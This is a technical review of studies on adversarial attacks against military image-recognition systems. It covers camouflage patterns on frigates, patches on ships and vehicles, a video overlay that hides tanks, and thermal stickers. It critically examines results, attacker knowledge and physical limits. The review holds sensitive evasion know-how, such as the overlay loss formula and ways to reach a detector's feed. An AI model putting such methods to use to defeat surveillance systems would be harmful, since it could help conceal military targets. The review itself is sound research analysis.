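A pattern might work simply by covering parts of the frigate that the classifier needs. To check this, the team filled the marked areas with pieces of cruise-ship photographs and, in another test, with a checkerboard. All the classifiers still confidently labelled the frigates military, so neither strong contrast nor real cruise-ship detail was enough to mislead them. However, the patterns the team optimised against a single classifier were striped, so unoptimised stripes would have been a closer comparison than a checkerboard.

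### Results by what the attacker knows

One generator trained against the 18-layer narrow classifier. The team then tried its pattern on photographs of six frigates, using that classifier and five others:

| Classifier tested | What the generator had access to | Result on six frigates |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 18 layers | The classifier itself (white-box) | 5 labelled civilian |
| Narrow, 34 layers | The training photographs (grey-box) | 1 labelled civilian |
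| Narrow, 50 layers | The training photographs (grey-box) | Less reliable labels |
| Broad, 18 layers | The design | No effect |
| Broad, 34 and 50 layers | Neither (black-box) | No effect |

Løkken and colleagues count all three broad classifiers as black-box. By their own definition, the 18-layer one should be grey-box, because the generator had trained against a classifier of the same design.

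A second generator, trained against the 18-layer broad classifier, fooled it easily and also made the 18-layer narrow classifier mislabel one of the six frigates. The team thinks the training data explains why this generator had some effect on a narrow classifier, while the generator trained against a narrow classifier had no effect on a broad one. The broad classifier had learned from frigates, cruise ships and many other types, and a generator trained against the narrow classifier had no information about those other types.

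The team was surprised that the broad generator seemed to do more damage to the 50-layer narrow classifier than to the 50-layer broad one, even though the generator had access to the broad classifier's training photographs. The team calls its results somewhat inconclusive. These comparisons depend on one or two photographs, so they are weak evidence on whether an attacker gains more from knowing a classifier's design or its training data.

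The team also trained a generator against all four narrow classifiers at once, with a different goal of pushing each classifier's confidence in "military" below 25%. The researchers describe this as making the networks less sure instead of fooling them completely. But with only two classes, the confidences add up to 100%, so less than 25% for "military" means more than 75% for "civilian". A generator that fully reached this goal would cause the classifiers to give wrong labels, whereas a target of about 50% would have left the classification uncertain.

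The camouflage pattern was partly successful. Each of the four classifiers labelled at least two of the six frigates civilian and at least one military, and several of the military labels were uncertain. A single pattern can therefore weaken several networks, but the generator had trained against all four of them. The team did not test the pattern on a fifth, unfamiliar network, so a navy facing an unknown enemy system cannot tell from these results whether it would work.

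Lowering the classifier's confidence helps a warship only if the system treats uncertain cases as harmless. A frigate classified as military with 60% confidence would not trigger a port alarm that requires more than 90%, but if the port sends every uncertain case to an operator, the camouflage draws attention to the ship.

### From six photographs to a painted ship

With only six photographs, the success rates are very uncertain. If a pattern succeeds on five of six, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 36% to nearly 100%, and if it fails on all six, the true rate could still be as high as 46%. The difference between five successes and none is unlikely to be chance, so the narrow generator's pattern did depend on the classifier it trained against. But chance could easily explain a difference between one success and none.

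The six photographs may not have been new to the generators either. They have the same photographers, in the same order, as the six pictures that illustrate the team's 500 marked frigates. The team also describes no separate test set for the generators. If the generators trained on these photographs, they might do worse on other frigates.

The attack was easier because the classifier had only two classes, so any frigate it did not label military was labelled civilian. A classifier with twenty ship types could instead label the frigate a "corvette", which would help the attacker little. By comparison, Reifschneider's hull patches hid some attack boats from the camera but never caused one to be classified as a harmless vessel.

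The Norwegian classifiers used greyscale pictures, so they could not rely on hull colour. In 2022 the U.S. Naval Institute published a proposal for new ship camouflage against image-recognition software. It describes a hypothetical network that associates grey hulls with warships and black, blue or green ones with container ships. A navy could fool such a network by repainting a destroyer in a plain colour, without an optimised pattern. The Norwegian experiments do not show whether colour would have made the classifiers harder or easier to fool.

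The most important limitation is that the team only overlaid the patterns on photographs and did not paint a ship. They also describe no step that bends or foreshortens the patterns to follow the hull. Real stripes on a frigate look narrower when the ship turns towards the camera, and flare, shadow and spray change their brightness across the hull. The Russian navy has painted deceptive schemes such as false bows on real ships since 2023. According to *Russian Navy Deceptive Camouflage* (2023), these may lead to misidentification in low-resolution satellite images, but that judgement is based on pictures, not on a classifier test.

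In the April study, which came closer to field conditions, Løkken and colleagues degraded the patterns in several ways. The more they degraded the patterns, the harder it became to fool the classifier. They noted in September that the patterns withstood added noise or clutter better than a loss of contrast or resolution.

This makes sense, because random noise largely cancels out over many pixels, as it did in the linear model. Haze weakens the whole pattern at once, and from far enough away the camera can't resolve the pattern at all. Suppose a 120-metre frigate has stripes two metres wide. If the ship is 600 pixels long in the image, each stripe is ten pixels wide. At ten times the distance, a stripe is one pixel wide. At twenty times, the ship is 30 pixels long and neighbouring black and white stripes merge into grey, so the paint no longer protects the ship if a classifier can still recognise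 its outline.

The team also included such degradation when training new generators, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over viewpoints for their turtle. Initial results suggested that this makes the patterns more robust.

### Dazzle paint in the World Wars

The Norwegian researchers compare their patterns to dazzle, the high-contrast geometric paint on Allied ships in the First World War, which navies also tried in the Second. Dazzle's designers wanted to spoil a submarine commander's estimates of a ship's course and speed, not to hide the ship. The commander needed those estimates to aim his torpedo at the point the ship would reach when the torpedo arrived. In October 1917 the British Admiralty ordered the paint for all its merchant ships, and more than 4,000 of them received it.

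The First World War provides little evidence that dazzle camouflage worked. Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024), in *Dazzle camouflage*, report that enemy attacks sank, damaged or captured 1,523 Allied ships in 1916, 3,725 in 1917 and 1,649 in 1918. But submarine activity tripled in 1917 and convoys began in the middle of that year, so the effect of the paint cannot be isolated. According to Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) "Ship camouflage" 105 years on*, the British concluded after the war that there was no clear evidence that dazzle had ever confused the enemy. The Americans celebrated losing only 1% of their painted ships, but did not compare these with unpainted ones.

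Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the first known measurements in 1919. He showed observers painted model ships through a periscope and had them set a dial to the direction each ship seemed to be heading. He reported errors of up to about 60°. Meese and Strong reanalysed his data and attributed only about 7° to the paint. They found that another 19° to 23° came from a tendency to see any ship, dazzle-painted or not, as sailing parallel to the horizon.

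Lovell and colleagues repeated the test online with 16 people and a computer model of the liner Mauretania in six colour schemes. A pattern of circles in false perspective turned the ship's apparent heading by about 10°. This error added to the horizon effect on some courses and cancelled part of it on others. In simulated torpedo attacks, the paint helped only if the ship was fast and the horizon effect on the submariner was small.

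Speed matters because the error in the ship's predicted position grows with the distance it covers while the torpedo is running. A ship at 10 metres per second travels 600 metres in a minute, so a 10° error in its course puts the predicted position about 105 metres from the true one. At half that speed the error is 52 metres, and the torpedo may still hit a long hull.

Dazzle paint probably had little direct effect on estimates of speed. A 100-metre ship doing 45 km/h, seen side-on from a kilometre away, moves across the view at only 0.7° per second, too slow for a painted pattern to distort its apparent motion much. The paint could still have caused a wrong speed estimate indirectly, by making the submariner mistake the class of ship.

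Dazzle and the Norwegian patterns both put bold shapes on a hull, but they cause different errors. Dazzle shifted estimates of a ship's heading by a few degrees, and because it exploited ordinary human vision, it did not have to be designed for a particular submariner. An optimised pattern can make a classifier label a frigate as civilian, but may have no effect on a network trained on other pictures. Most of the 60° error in Blodgett's results disappeared once researchers separated the effect of the paint from errors that people also make with plain ships, which is a reason for caution about early claims for camouflage. The Norwegian tests guard against that mistake by including unaltered frigates and checkerboards for comparison.

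### False ships in maritime detectors

The Norwegian team attacked only classifiers, but a port camera needs a detector. *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models* (Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues, 2025) tests how well attacks transfer between detectors. Most of this second team works at Åbo Akademi University in Finland, and one member works at Delft University of Technology.

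The team used three public collections of camera images. ABOships-PLUS, filmed from a sightseeing boat, shows mostly small vessels, SeaShips shows mostly large ones, and the Singapore Maritime Dataset shows both. The researchers trained six versions of YOLO on each collection and on every combination of them, which gave 42 detectors. They used each detector as the stand-in for attacks on all 42, including itself, for 1,764 attacks in total.

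The attacks were digital and changed each pixel by at most eight brightness levels over ten steps, using a method similar to projected gradient descent. They were designed to make a detector report ships that do not exist. Because the team had merged all vessel types into one class, "maritime object", the study provides evidence on false detections but not on whether an attack can make a detector mistake a warship for a civilian ship.

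The team measured damage as the relative fall in mAP, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.72 counts as 10%. On average, attacks made with the weakest version of YOLO lowered mAP by 9%, and those made with the strongest lowered it by 11%. The results also varied with the images that the attacker's stand-in had learned from:

| Attacker's training images | Mean fall in mAP, all victims | Mean fall, victims that share none of these images |
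|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | 13.5% | 2.2% |
| SeaShips | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Singapore Maritime Dataset | 9.1% | 7.4% |

The attacker's apparent need for the victim's training data in the ABOships-PLUS row may instead reflect which detectors were easiest to attack. Detectors trained on ABOships-PLUS suffered the most from attacks, which the team attributes to small vessels that blend into the background. Excluding victims that share these images therefore also excludes all the easiest victims. The other two rows keep some of the easy victims, and shared data makes much less difference there.

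Manasut and colleagues also found that the YOLO version made no significant difference when attacker and victim shared no training images. That finding needs checking, because they report 1,332 attacks without shared images and 432 with them, but the experiment's design implies that these counts are swapped.

mAP is a poor measure of this kind of attack, so a fall of only about 10% does not show that the attack is harmless. Suppose a detector finds all ten real boats with a confidence of 0.9 and adds 100 false ones at 0.6. The average precision stays at 1, because every real boat ranks above every false one. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the operator's screen shows 110 boats. For a port, the number of false boxes per image would be a more useful measure of the attack than mAP.

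The team envisions an autonomous ferry as the target and acknowledges that a real-time attack would take considerable computing power. As with any digital attack, the attacker would also need access to the ferry's image feed.

### Patches on ships seen from above

Paint on a ship's sides does little against a satellite or drone overhead, so the U.S. Naval Institute's proposal calls for markings over the entire ship. In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested patches for this view on HRSC2016, a public collection of 1,061 overhead images containing 2,976 ships.

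They trained three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector to find ships and optimised a patch against each. The main goal was to lower the highest confidence that the detector gave to any box, so this was an attempt at suppression. The calculation also favoured smooth patterns and colours that a printer can reproduce. The team then pasted the patches onto ships in the test images, and did the same with patches of random noise to see how much damage came from simply covering part of the ship. The table gives the attack success rates:

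| Detector | Random patch | Patch made for this detector | Patches made for the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-M (largest) | 7.1% | 54.1% | 34.5% and 31.3% |
| YOLOv5-S | 10.5% | 49.3% | 38.3% and 41.9% |
| YOLOv5-N (smallest) | 7.6% | 58.0% | 49.9% and 49.5% |

The optimised patches succeeded about five to eight times as often as the random ones, so covering part of the ship explains only a small share of the effect. Average precision fell from 99% to between 31% and 39%. The reported success rate of 49.9% for the patch made on YOLOv5-M and tested on YOLOv5-N is doubtful, because the improvement that Liu and colleagues describe implies a rate of 39.7%.

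These patches transferred much better than the Norwegian pattern did to the broad classifiers. All three detectors belong to the same family and were trained on the same images, although the team calls this black-box transfer. An attacker would rarely know these details about a military system, so the figures are closer to a best case for the attacker.

The team's own contribution was to vary the brightness, blur and simulated rain only on the ships during optimisation, not on the background. This raised the success rate on YOLOv5-M from 42% to 54%. On the two smaller detectors, the rate changed by about one percentage point, up for one and down for the other.

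Liu and colleagues did not test a printed patch. They note that their success rates are low compared with attacks on everyday photographs, probably because a patch covers little of a large ship and may miss its key features. Size would also be a practical problem, because at half a metre per pixel, a patch 20 pixels wide corresponds to ten metres of deck that must stay clear of equipment, helicopters and crew. An analyst who looked at the image would probably notice such a patch, but one who checks only the detector's boxes would have no reason to look at that part of the sea.

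## Dutch tests of an overlay that hides military vehicles in visible and infrared video

In 2024, Van Lier and two colleagues at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, tested whether one faint pattern, added to every frame of a video, could stop a neural network from detecting military vehicles. The attack is digital and leaves the vehicles unchanged. The researchers had visible and infrared video of the same vehicles, so they could also test a pattern made for one sensor on images from another.

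### Nine vehicles filmed at up to 4,500 metres

A US Army night-vision laboratory recorded the videos for developers of automatic target recognition, according to DSIAC's *ATR Algorithm Development Image Database*. Seven of the nine vehicles are Soviet-designed military vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier. The other two are a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove round a circle 100 metres across at about 16 km/h while the cameras filmed it for about a minute. A lap takes 71 seconds at that speed, so each video shows the vehicle from nearly every side. The TNO team used recordings from eight distances, at 500-metre intervals from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. It had visible-light video by day and mid-wave infrared video by day and night.

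The team took a YOLOv3 detector pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it further on every 15th frame of the infrared daytime videos. It trained two more detectors in the same way, one for infrared at night and one for visible light, then tested each detector on all the frames of the videos. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024), which uses the same database, describes the backgrounds as stationary and similar, and successive frames as almost identical. The detectors were therefore tested on vehicles and terrain they had already seen. Even so, the mAP of the infrared daytime detector fell from 0.86 at 1,000 metres to 0.48 at 3,000 metres and 0.10 at 4,500 metres.

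### Optimising for an empty detection list

The attack belongs to the same family as the one that Manasut and colleagues used to make detectors report false ships, but here the aim is to leave the detector with an empty list of objects. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, developed both versions. They start from the error measure that trains the detector, which has separate terms for the position of each real object, its label and its objectness, plus a penalty for reporting objects where there are none. If the attacker declares the correct answer to be "no objects", only that penalty remains:

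$$L(x+n,\varnothing) = -\lambda\sum_{i}\log\big(1-C_i(x+n)\big)$$

Here *x* is a video frame, *n* is the overlay and ∅ is the empty list. $C_i$ is the objectness score of candidate box *i*, and λ is a fixed weight. Before weighting by λ, a box with an objectness of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, and one with 0.1 adds only 0.1. The software lowers the sum over many frames in small steps, much like projected gradient descent. The class probabilities don't appear in the formula, so the overlay works against the detection of any type of object. That may be one reason it also works on vehicles the attacker did not use to make it.

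A fixed overlay, like the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is less damaging than a change calculated for each frame, but much faster to apply. On one version of YOLOv3, Chow and colleagues needed 0.37 seconds to attack a single photograph and only 0.0014 seconds to add a finished overlay. Video at 30 frames per second leaves 0.033 seconds per frame, so only the overlay is fast enough. The overlay cut that detector's mAP from 0.73 to 0.20, while attacks calculated for each photograph cut it to less than 0.01.

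Van Lier and colleagues compared overlays with limits from 4 to 11 brightness steps per pixel, on the infrared daytime videos:

| Largest change per pixel | mAP | Vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| No overlay | 0.59 | 70% |
| 4/255 | 0.39 | 72% |
| 6/255 | 0.16 | 37% |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 4% |
| 11/255 | 0.00 | 2% |

With four steps, the detector's mAP dropped by a third, but it still found as many vehicles as before. With eight steps, it found almost none. The team chose eight because, when they looked at the images themselves, they found the pattern easier to see from nine steps upwards. They did not test this on trained operators, who they think might notice the pattern.

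### Other ranges and other vehicles

To test how much data an attacker needs, the team made one overlay using only videos taken at 1,500 metres and applied it at the seven other distances. The mean mAP in daytime infrared fell from 0.55 to 0.07. A second overlay, made from videos of the BMP-2 and the SUV, lowered the mean mAP for the seven other vehicles from 0.62 to 0.02.

The study's abstract gives a median mAP loss of more than 95% for both tests. The detailed results support this for the vehicles, with a median of 97%, but give a median of 90% for the distances, where the loss ranges from 78% at 2,500 metres to 100% at 4,500 metres. The 100% loss means little, because the detector hardly worked at that distance even without an attack. The results at 1,000 and 2,000 metres are the most convincing, where the detector's mAP dropped from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

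The overlays were less effective in the other two recording conditions. An overlay made for infrared at night and tested on the same seven vehicles reduced mAP by 87% on average, and one made for visible light by 75%. In visible light, the score for the BTR-70 fell only from 0.92 to 0.41, so the detector still found that vehicle fairly often.

Two control patterns show that the damage did not come from added noise in general. Random noise with the same limit lowered the mean mAP at the seven distances by about 1%. The real overlay with its pixels shuffled lowered it by 16%, compared with 89% for the original. The shuffled pattern is the fairer control because it contains the same brightness changes in a different order. Random noise is usually weaker because many of its changes are close to zero, whereas optimisation tends to push pixels towards the limit.

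All these tests used a single collection of videos with similar backgrounds, so an overlay made from footage of two vehicles was also made from terrain like that behind the other seven. The results show that an attacker doesn't need pictures of every vehicle at every distance. The team did not test whether the overlay would work in a different landscape, or in rain or haze.

### Moving an overlay to another sensor

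The team next applied each two-vehicle overlay to the two recording conditions for which it was not made. The table gives the average reduction in mAP:

| Overlay made for | Tested on infrared, day | Tested on infrared, night | Tested on visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

The visible-light overlay barely affected the infrared detectors, but the infrared overlays reduced the visible-light detector's mAP by 18% to 29%, far more than the 1% reduction from random noise in the earlier test. Van Lier and colleagues conclude that the attack no longer succeeds on another camera, which fairly describes only the visible-light overlay.

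The difference may not be due to the sensors alone, because each recording condition also had its own detector, so moving an overlay changed both the images and the network. The reduction also fell from 97% to 39% between day and night, although both sets of videos are mid-wave infrared, which suggests that the type of sensor is only part of the explanation.

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) reports an older experiment in which only the network changed. Perturbations made for one detector lowered its mAP from 0.59 to 0.04. On a detector of the same design trained on more photographs, they lowered it from 0.61 to 0.22, about 70% of the original effect. The comparison with TNO's fixed overlays is rough because these perturbations were made separately for each photograph. A cleaner test would be to train one detector on visible and infrared frames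 together and apply both overlays to it.

The result is encouraging for a vehicle with one camera of each type if the attacker can reach only one video feed. An overlay that hides a tank from the infrared detector would probably leave it visible to the visible-light detector, and the disagreement could trigger an alarm. But an attacker who can reach both feeds can make a separate overlay for each, and then the relevant figures are the 97% and 75% on the table's diagonal. If both cameras send their images to the same computer, a single break-in could give the attacker access to both feeds.

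### What the attacker needs

In TNO's scenario, the attacker needs the complete detector, including its weights, to make the overlay. The team suggests that an insider in a joint project could supply the detector, or that an attacker could steal it, intercept it while several partners train it together, or recover it from captured equipment. To use the finished overlay, the attacker needs access only to the detector's input, and might gain it through a supplier, a software update or maintenance work.

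The team considers a successful attack generally unlikely, because military systems have several layers of security, but thinks the consequences could be severe. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that an enemy with that much access could do worse, for example by freezing the video or replacing it with footage of an empty field. The overlay's advantage is that the operator keeps seeing a live and apparently normal picture. This helps the attacker only if the operator relies on the detector's boxes, since anyone who watches the video closely can still see the tank.

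The attack may face a further obstacle that the team does not discuss. The videos are greyscale, but YOLOv3 requires three colour channels, so the software copies each frame into all three. The overlay also has three channels, and if these differ, a greyscale camera's output cannot hold the full overlay. The attacker would then have to insert it after the copying step, inside the computer that runs the detector, or make a weaker single-channel version.

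The overlay also leaves traces because it contains fine detail that a camera's optics would normally blur. This detail can make losslessly compressed files larger and show up in an analysis of the image's spatial frequencies. An empty detection list is also suspicious if the detector normally reports people and cars all day. Motion detectors that do not use neural networks would be unaffected, and all the vehicles in these videos were moving. Other TNO researchers have since worked on detecting attacks, although *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) deals with poisoned training data, not overlays.

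### Physical attacks on thermal cameras

An attacker without access to the video has to change what the camera records. With a thermal camera, one way is to change a surface's emissivity, which is the amount of heat radiation it emits, as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature. An opaque surface with low emissivity also reflects more radiation from its surroundings. Over all wavelengths, the radiation leaving the surface is:

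$$M = \varepsilon\sigma T^4 + (1-\varepsilon)\sigma T_s^4$$

In this formula, ε is the surface's emissivity, *T* is its temperature, $T_s$ is the temperature of the surroundings it reflects (both in kelvin) and σ is a physical constant. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives emissivities of about 0.8 for a car body and 0.1 for aluminium. If both are at 30°C and reflect a cold sky at 0°C, the car body looks to a thermal camera like a perfect emitter at about 25°C, and the aluminium like one at about 3°C. A camera that records only part of the infrared spectrum would give somewhat different values. If the surroundings are also at 30°C, the two surfaces look the same and any pattern made from them disappears.

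Zhu and colleagues put optimised shapes of thin aluminium film on two real cars and photographed them in car parks with a thermal camera. With the engine running, the Faster R-CNN detector missed the cars in 91% of cases, compared with 6% with randomly shaped stickers and less than 1% with none. After the engines had been off for an hour, it still missed 88%. In a simulation, six detectors that the team had not used to design the shapes missed between 73% and 96% of the cars. Some of those detectors performed poorly even without the optimised shapes. YOLOv3, for example, missed 25% of the plain cars and 50% of those with random shapes.

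Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, tested patterns on people's upper bodies, and also built a panel whose emissivity changes with an electric voltage. The group, most of whose members work at China's National University of Defense Technology, wanted a pattern that could adapt to its background. The table shows how often the patterns hid a person:

| Pattern | Indoors | In a field | In a city |
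|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general | 94% | 82% | 53% |
| Fixed, designed for fields | 93% | 91% | 31% |
| Fixed, designed for cities | 94% | 69% | 80% |
| Switchable panel, field pattern | – | 82% | 42% |
| Switchable panel, city pattern | – | 69% | 56% |

The choice of pattern clearly matters outdoors, since the pattern designed for fields did very badly in a city. The panel can switch between patterns, but in each setting it did worse than the fixed pattern designed for that setting. The study's abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.55% for "dynamic patches", but the panel's best result was 82%.

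The patterns were also much less effective against some detectors. In a digital test, the general pattern hid 81% of people from YOLOv5, the detector used to design it, but only 24% from the newer YOLOv8. But newer detectors can still be fooled. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested clothing with insulating patches against YOLOv9. The clothing hid the wearer in 80% of cases indoors and 77% outdoors, compared with 27% and 23% for patches in random positions.

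None of these tests used a military vehicle, and the distances were much shorter than in TNO's videos. Chen and colleagues did most of their tests at 2 to 8 metres, and the indoor success rate fell from 98% at the shortest distance to 90% at the longest. Through the same lens, a square that is 40 pixels wide at 8 metres would be about a third of a pixel wide at 1,000 metres. A telephoto lens can enlarge it again, but the air in between still reduces the contrast. Chen and colleagues also designed their patterns for long-wave infrared, while TNO's videos are in mid-wave infrared. By day, a patch that looks cold in the long-wave band could look bright in the mid-wave band because it reflects sunlight.

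Some attacks on thermal cameras do not involve the target. A University of Florida team found that other heat sources can make the cameras in autonomous vehicles and drones show obstacles that are not there, according to heise online's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked*. The attacker does not need physical access to the camera.

A visible-light camera would probably expose several of these tricks. Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested insulating patches hidden inside clothing that looks ordinary from outside, so a visible-light detector should still find the wearer. That check fails if the attacker designs the object to fool both sensors at once, as in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026).

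## RAND's test of printed patches on a vehicle filmed by drone

The TNO overlay works only if the attacker can access the video feed. Zhang and colleagues at RAND assumed an enemy who cannot and so has to change the object itself. In their scenario, US forces use neural networks to search for a valuable enemy asset and people review only what the networks report, so the enemy wants the networks to miss the asset. The team ran two experiments on optical images. In one, they measured how much an attacker needs to know about the network. In the other, they printed adversarial patches, put them on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone.

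### How much the attacker needs to know

In the first experiment, which used CIFAR-10, even a black-box attack cut a small classifier's accuracy from 73% to 18%. The team made the attacks with the fast gradient sign method. The starting accuracy was low partly because the team chose a very simple network, as it had to train many versions.

The results give little guidance on which information to protect. Accuracy under attack was only one percentage point lower when the attacker knew the design than when the attacker had the training data. With 10,000 attacked pictures, the margin of error on such a difference is about one percentage point, and retraining the networks might change the results by more than that. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless advise US forces to give priority to protecting the weights and the training data.

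The black-box attacker also knew more about the target than the term "black-box" implies. When it guessed the design wrongly, it still used a network of the same type, at half the size. The team also suspects that CIFAR-10's pictures are so uniform that the attacker's network came to resemble the target. An attacker trying to fool a drone's detector would have to collect overhead pictures similar to the enemy's, which is much harder. The first Norwegian camouflage pattern had no effect on classifiers trained on a broader set of ships, so the drop to 18% may be close to the best a black-box attacker can do.

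### From digital patches to a Jeep in the desert

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, give the technical details of what appears to be the same Jeep test, since the vehicle, the photographer and the training data match. The team used a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, and trained three versions of it on satellite images, on aerial images of cars and on drone photographs of a Humvee in the desert. For each version it optimised a small patch of 160 by 160 pixels and a large one of 320 by 320. It then pasted the patches into test images and measured the mAP, here averaged over stricter overlap requirements than the usual 50%:

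| Detector trained on | No patch | Large random patch | Small optimised patch | Large optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Aerial images of cars | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Drone images of a Humvee | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this drop in mAP as a fall in detection rates to nearly zero, but mAP also falls when a detector finds the real vehicle and adds many false ones. Hartnett and colleagues also report recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. With the large patch, the Humvee detector's recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found most of the Humvees, but the patch filled the image with false boxes. On the aerial images of cars, recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01, so the large patch did hide the cars. A random patch of the same size lowered recall to 0.38 just by covering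 part of the image. The satellite detector worked so poorly without a patch that its results are only weak evidence of a patch's effect.

The patches produced false boxes because the team optimised them to raise the detector's overall error, which false detections raise as effectively as missed ones. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that, on the roof of a Jeep, such a patch would at best replace one detection with several others in the same place. They put it there for convenience, so that they could film it against many backgrounds. The test is therefore a poor guide to how well a patch designed to hide a vehicle could work.

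The team filmed 22 videos of the Jeep on a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). They fixed printed patches four feet (1.2 metres) square to the roof and laid others on the ground along the route. The sun caused strong glare, and dust or trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle.

The two accounts of the outcome differ. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches interfered with detection at low altitude, where the detector sometimes marked the Jeep as two objects, but the effect disappeared above about 100 feet (30 metres). Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. Both statements can be true, because the patches were meant to produce false boxes inside themselves and suppress other detections, and splitting the Jeep in two does neither. In either case, the detector still found the Jeep. Neither account gives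 the share of frames with errors, with and without patches, so they don't show how large the effect at low altitude was.

The team made several checks to find out where the attack failed. When it photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, the detector reported many false objects, so the patches still worked after printing. The attack also worked when the team pasted a patch digitally into the desert footage, so the desert scene was not the problem. But when the team photographed the Jeep by phone with several patches attached, the detector reported no false objects on the patches. The most likely causes are the size of the patches in the image and the light on them.

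### Resolution, viewing angle and colour

As with stripes on a distant frigate, the camera records less of a printed patch's detail from further away. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express this as the number of pattern cells that fall within one pixel of the camera image:

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

Here *R* is the number of cells across the patch, *s* is the width of the patch in metres and *g* is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The camera averages all the cells within a pixel into one colour. The RAND team does not give its camera's field of view. If it was 84°, about the same as on a common camera drone, an image 1,920 pixels wide taken from 100 feet would cover 55 metres of ground, or 2.9 centimetres per pixel. The patch would be 43 pixels wide, and ρ would be 3.7 for a pattern 160 cells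 across. From 400 feet, the patch would be only 11 pixels wide and ρ would be 15, so each pixel would average a block of about 225 cells.

The patches were very sensitive to small changes in size. In a digital test, Hartnett and colleagues shrank a patch to 89.5%, and the attack failed completely. Printing a patch for the Jeep changed its size far more. One pixel of the satellite images covers 30 centimetres, so a 160-pixel patch corresponds to a square 48 metres wide, and the print was 40 times smaller.

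Zhang and colleagues conclude that an enemy would need patches at least as large as football fields, which a moving vehicle cannot carry. Forty-eight metres is about the width of an American football field, but the figure depends on the images the team used to make the patches. Distance alone does not make a patch useless, because a telephoto lens enlarges the patch together with the vehicle. The patch's usefulness depends on whether the detector can recognise the vehicle from fewer pixels than the patch needs to work, and the Jeep test suggests that it can. With the assumed camera, a vehicle 4.5 metres long is 39 pixels long from 400 feet, which was enough for the detectors to recognise it in most frames, while the patch, at 11 pixels, had no effect.

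A flat patch on a roof also looks shorter when the camera sees it at an angle. Its apparent length is its real length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the camera's line of sight and the vertical, so at 60° it looks half as long. Zhang and colleagues also consider an aircraft at 25,000 feet watching from 250 kilometres away, which would see the roof almost edge-on. A patch 1.2 metres long would then look less than four centimetres long, and an attacker would have to put the pattern on the vehicle's sides.

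Shrestha and colleagues used a simulation to measure how quickly an attack weakens as the camera moves higher or views the patch at more of a slant. They placed a patch two metres wide on rendered trucks and pickups and tested it mainly on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. On one such network, with the camera almost directly overhead, the patch succeeded in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres, 18% from 30 to 40 metres and 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, success fell from 29% within 10° of the vertical to zero beyond 60°. The team had optimised the patch only for views within 8° of the vertical, so a patch made for slanted views might weaken less at those angles. Success dropped above about 30 metres, which is close to RAND's limit of 100 feet. At that height the simulated patch was about 47 pixels wide, similar to the estimate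 for RAND's patch.

Colour is the third source of loss, because a screen can show many colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The RAND team limited pixel values only to the range an image file allows. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They then optimised one set of patches using the colours the printer had produced and another using evenly spaced screen colours. Over three runs of each, the printable patches worked clearly better against three of six ordinary segmentation networks. They worked less well against a segmentation network that takes its classes from a text prompt, and against two of four detectors.

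An attacker can therefore allow for the printer's limits in advance, at least in simulation. Poor colour is also unlikely to explain most of RAND's failure, since the printed patches worked in close-up photographs. However, in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, practical restrictions together made patches much less effective. With a 1.2-metre patch, the size of RAND's prints, the success rate on one network fell from 4.2% with no restrictions to 0.1% when the team limited the colours and fine detail and kept the patch close to an ordinary decal design.

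### One exposure every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a good algorithm could track the vehicle even if the patch worked on 99% of frames. The detector would still find the vehicle in one frame out of 100, which at 30 frames a second means once every 3.3 seconds on average.

The calculation is correct if the video runs at 30 frames a second and errors are independent from one frame to the next, as the team assumes in a note. The interval is an average, so the vehicle has a 37% chance of staying hidden for 3.3 seconds (0.99 to the power of 100) and a 5% chance for ten seconds.

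Independence is the weak assumption. A vehicle at 50 km/h moves only 46 centimetres between two frames, and the drone sees it from almost the same angle and in the same light. If the patch works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. Suppose that the attack still fails in 1% of all frames, but that the failures come in runs. The average time from the start of one exposure to the start of the next is then:

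$$T = \frac{L}{f(1-a)}$$

*L* is the average length of an exposure in frames, *f* is the number of frames per second and *a* is the share of frames in which the attack works. With *f* at 30 and *a* at 0.99, the formula gives:

| Average length of an exposure | Average time between exposures |
|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3.3 seconds |
| 10 frames | 33 seconds |
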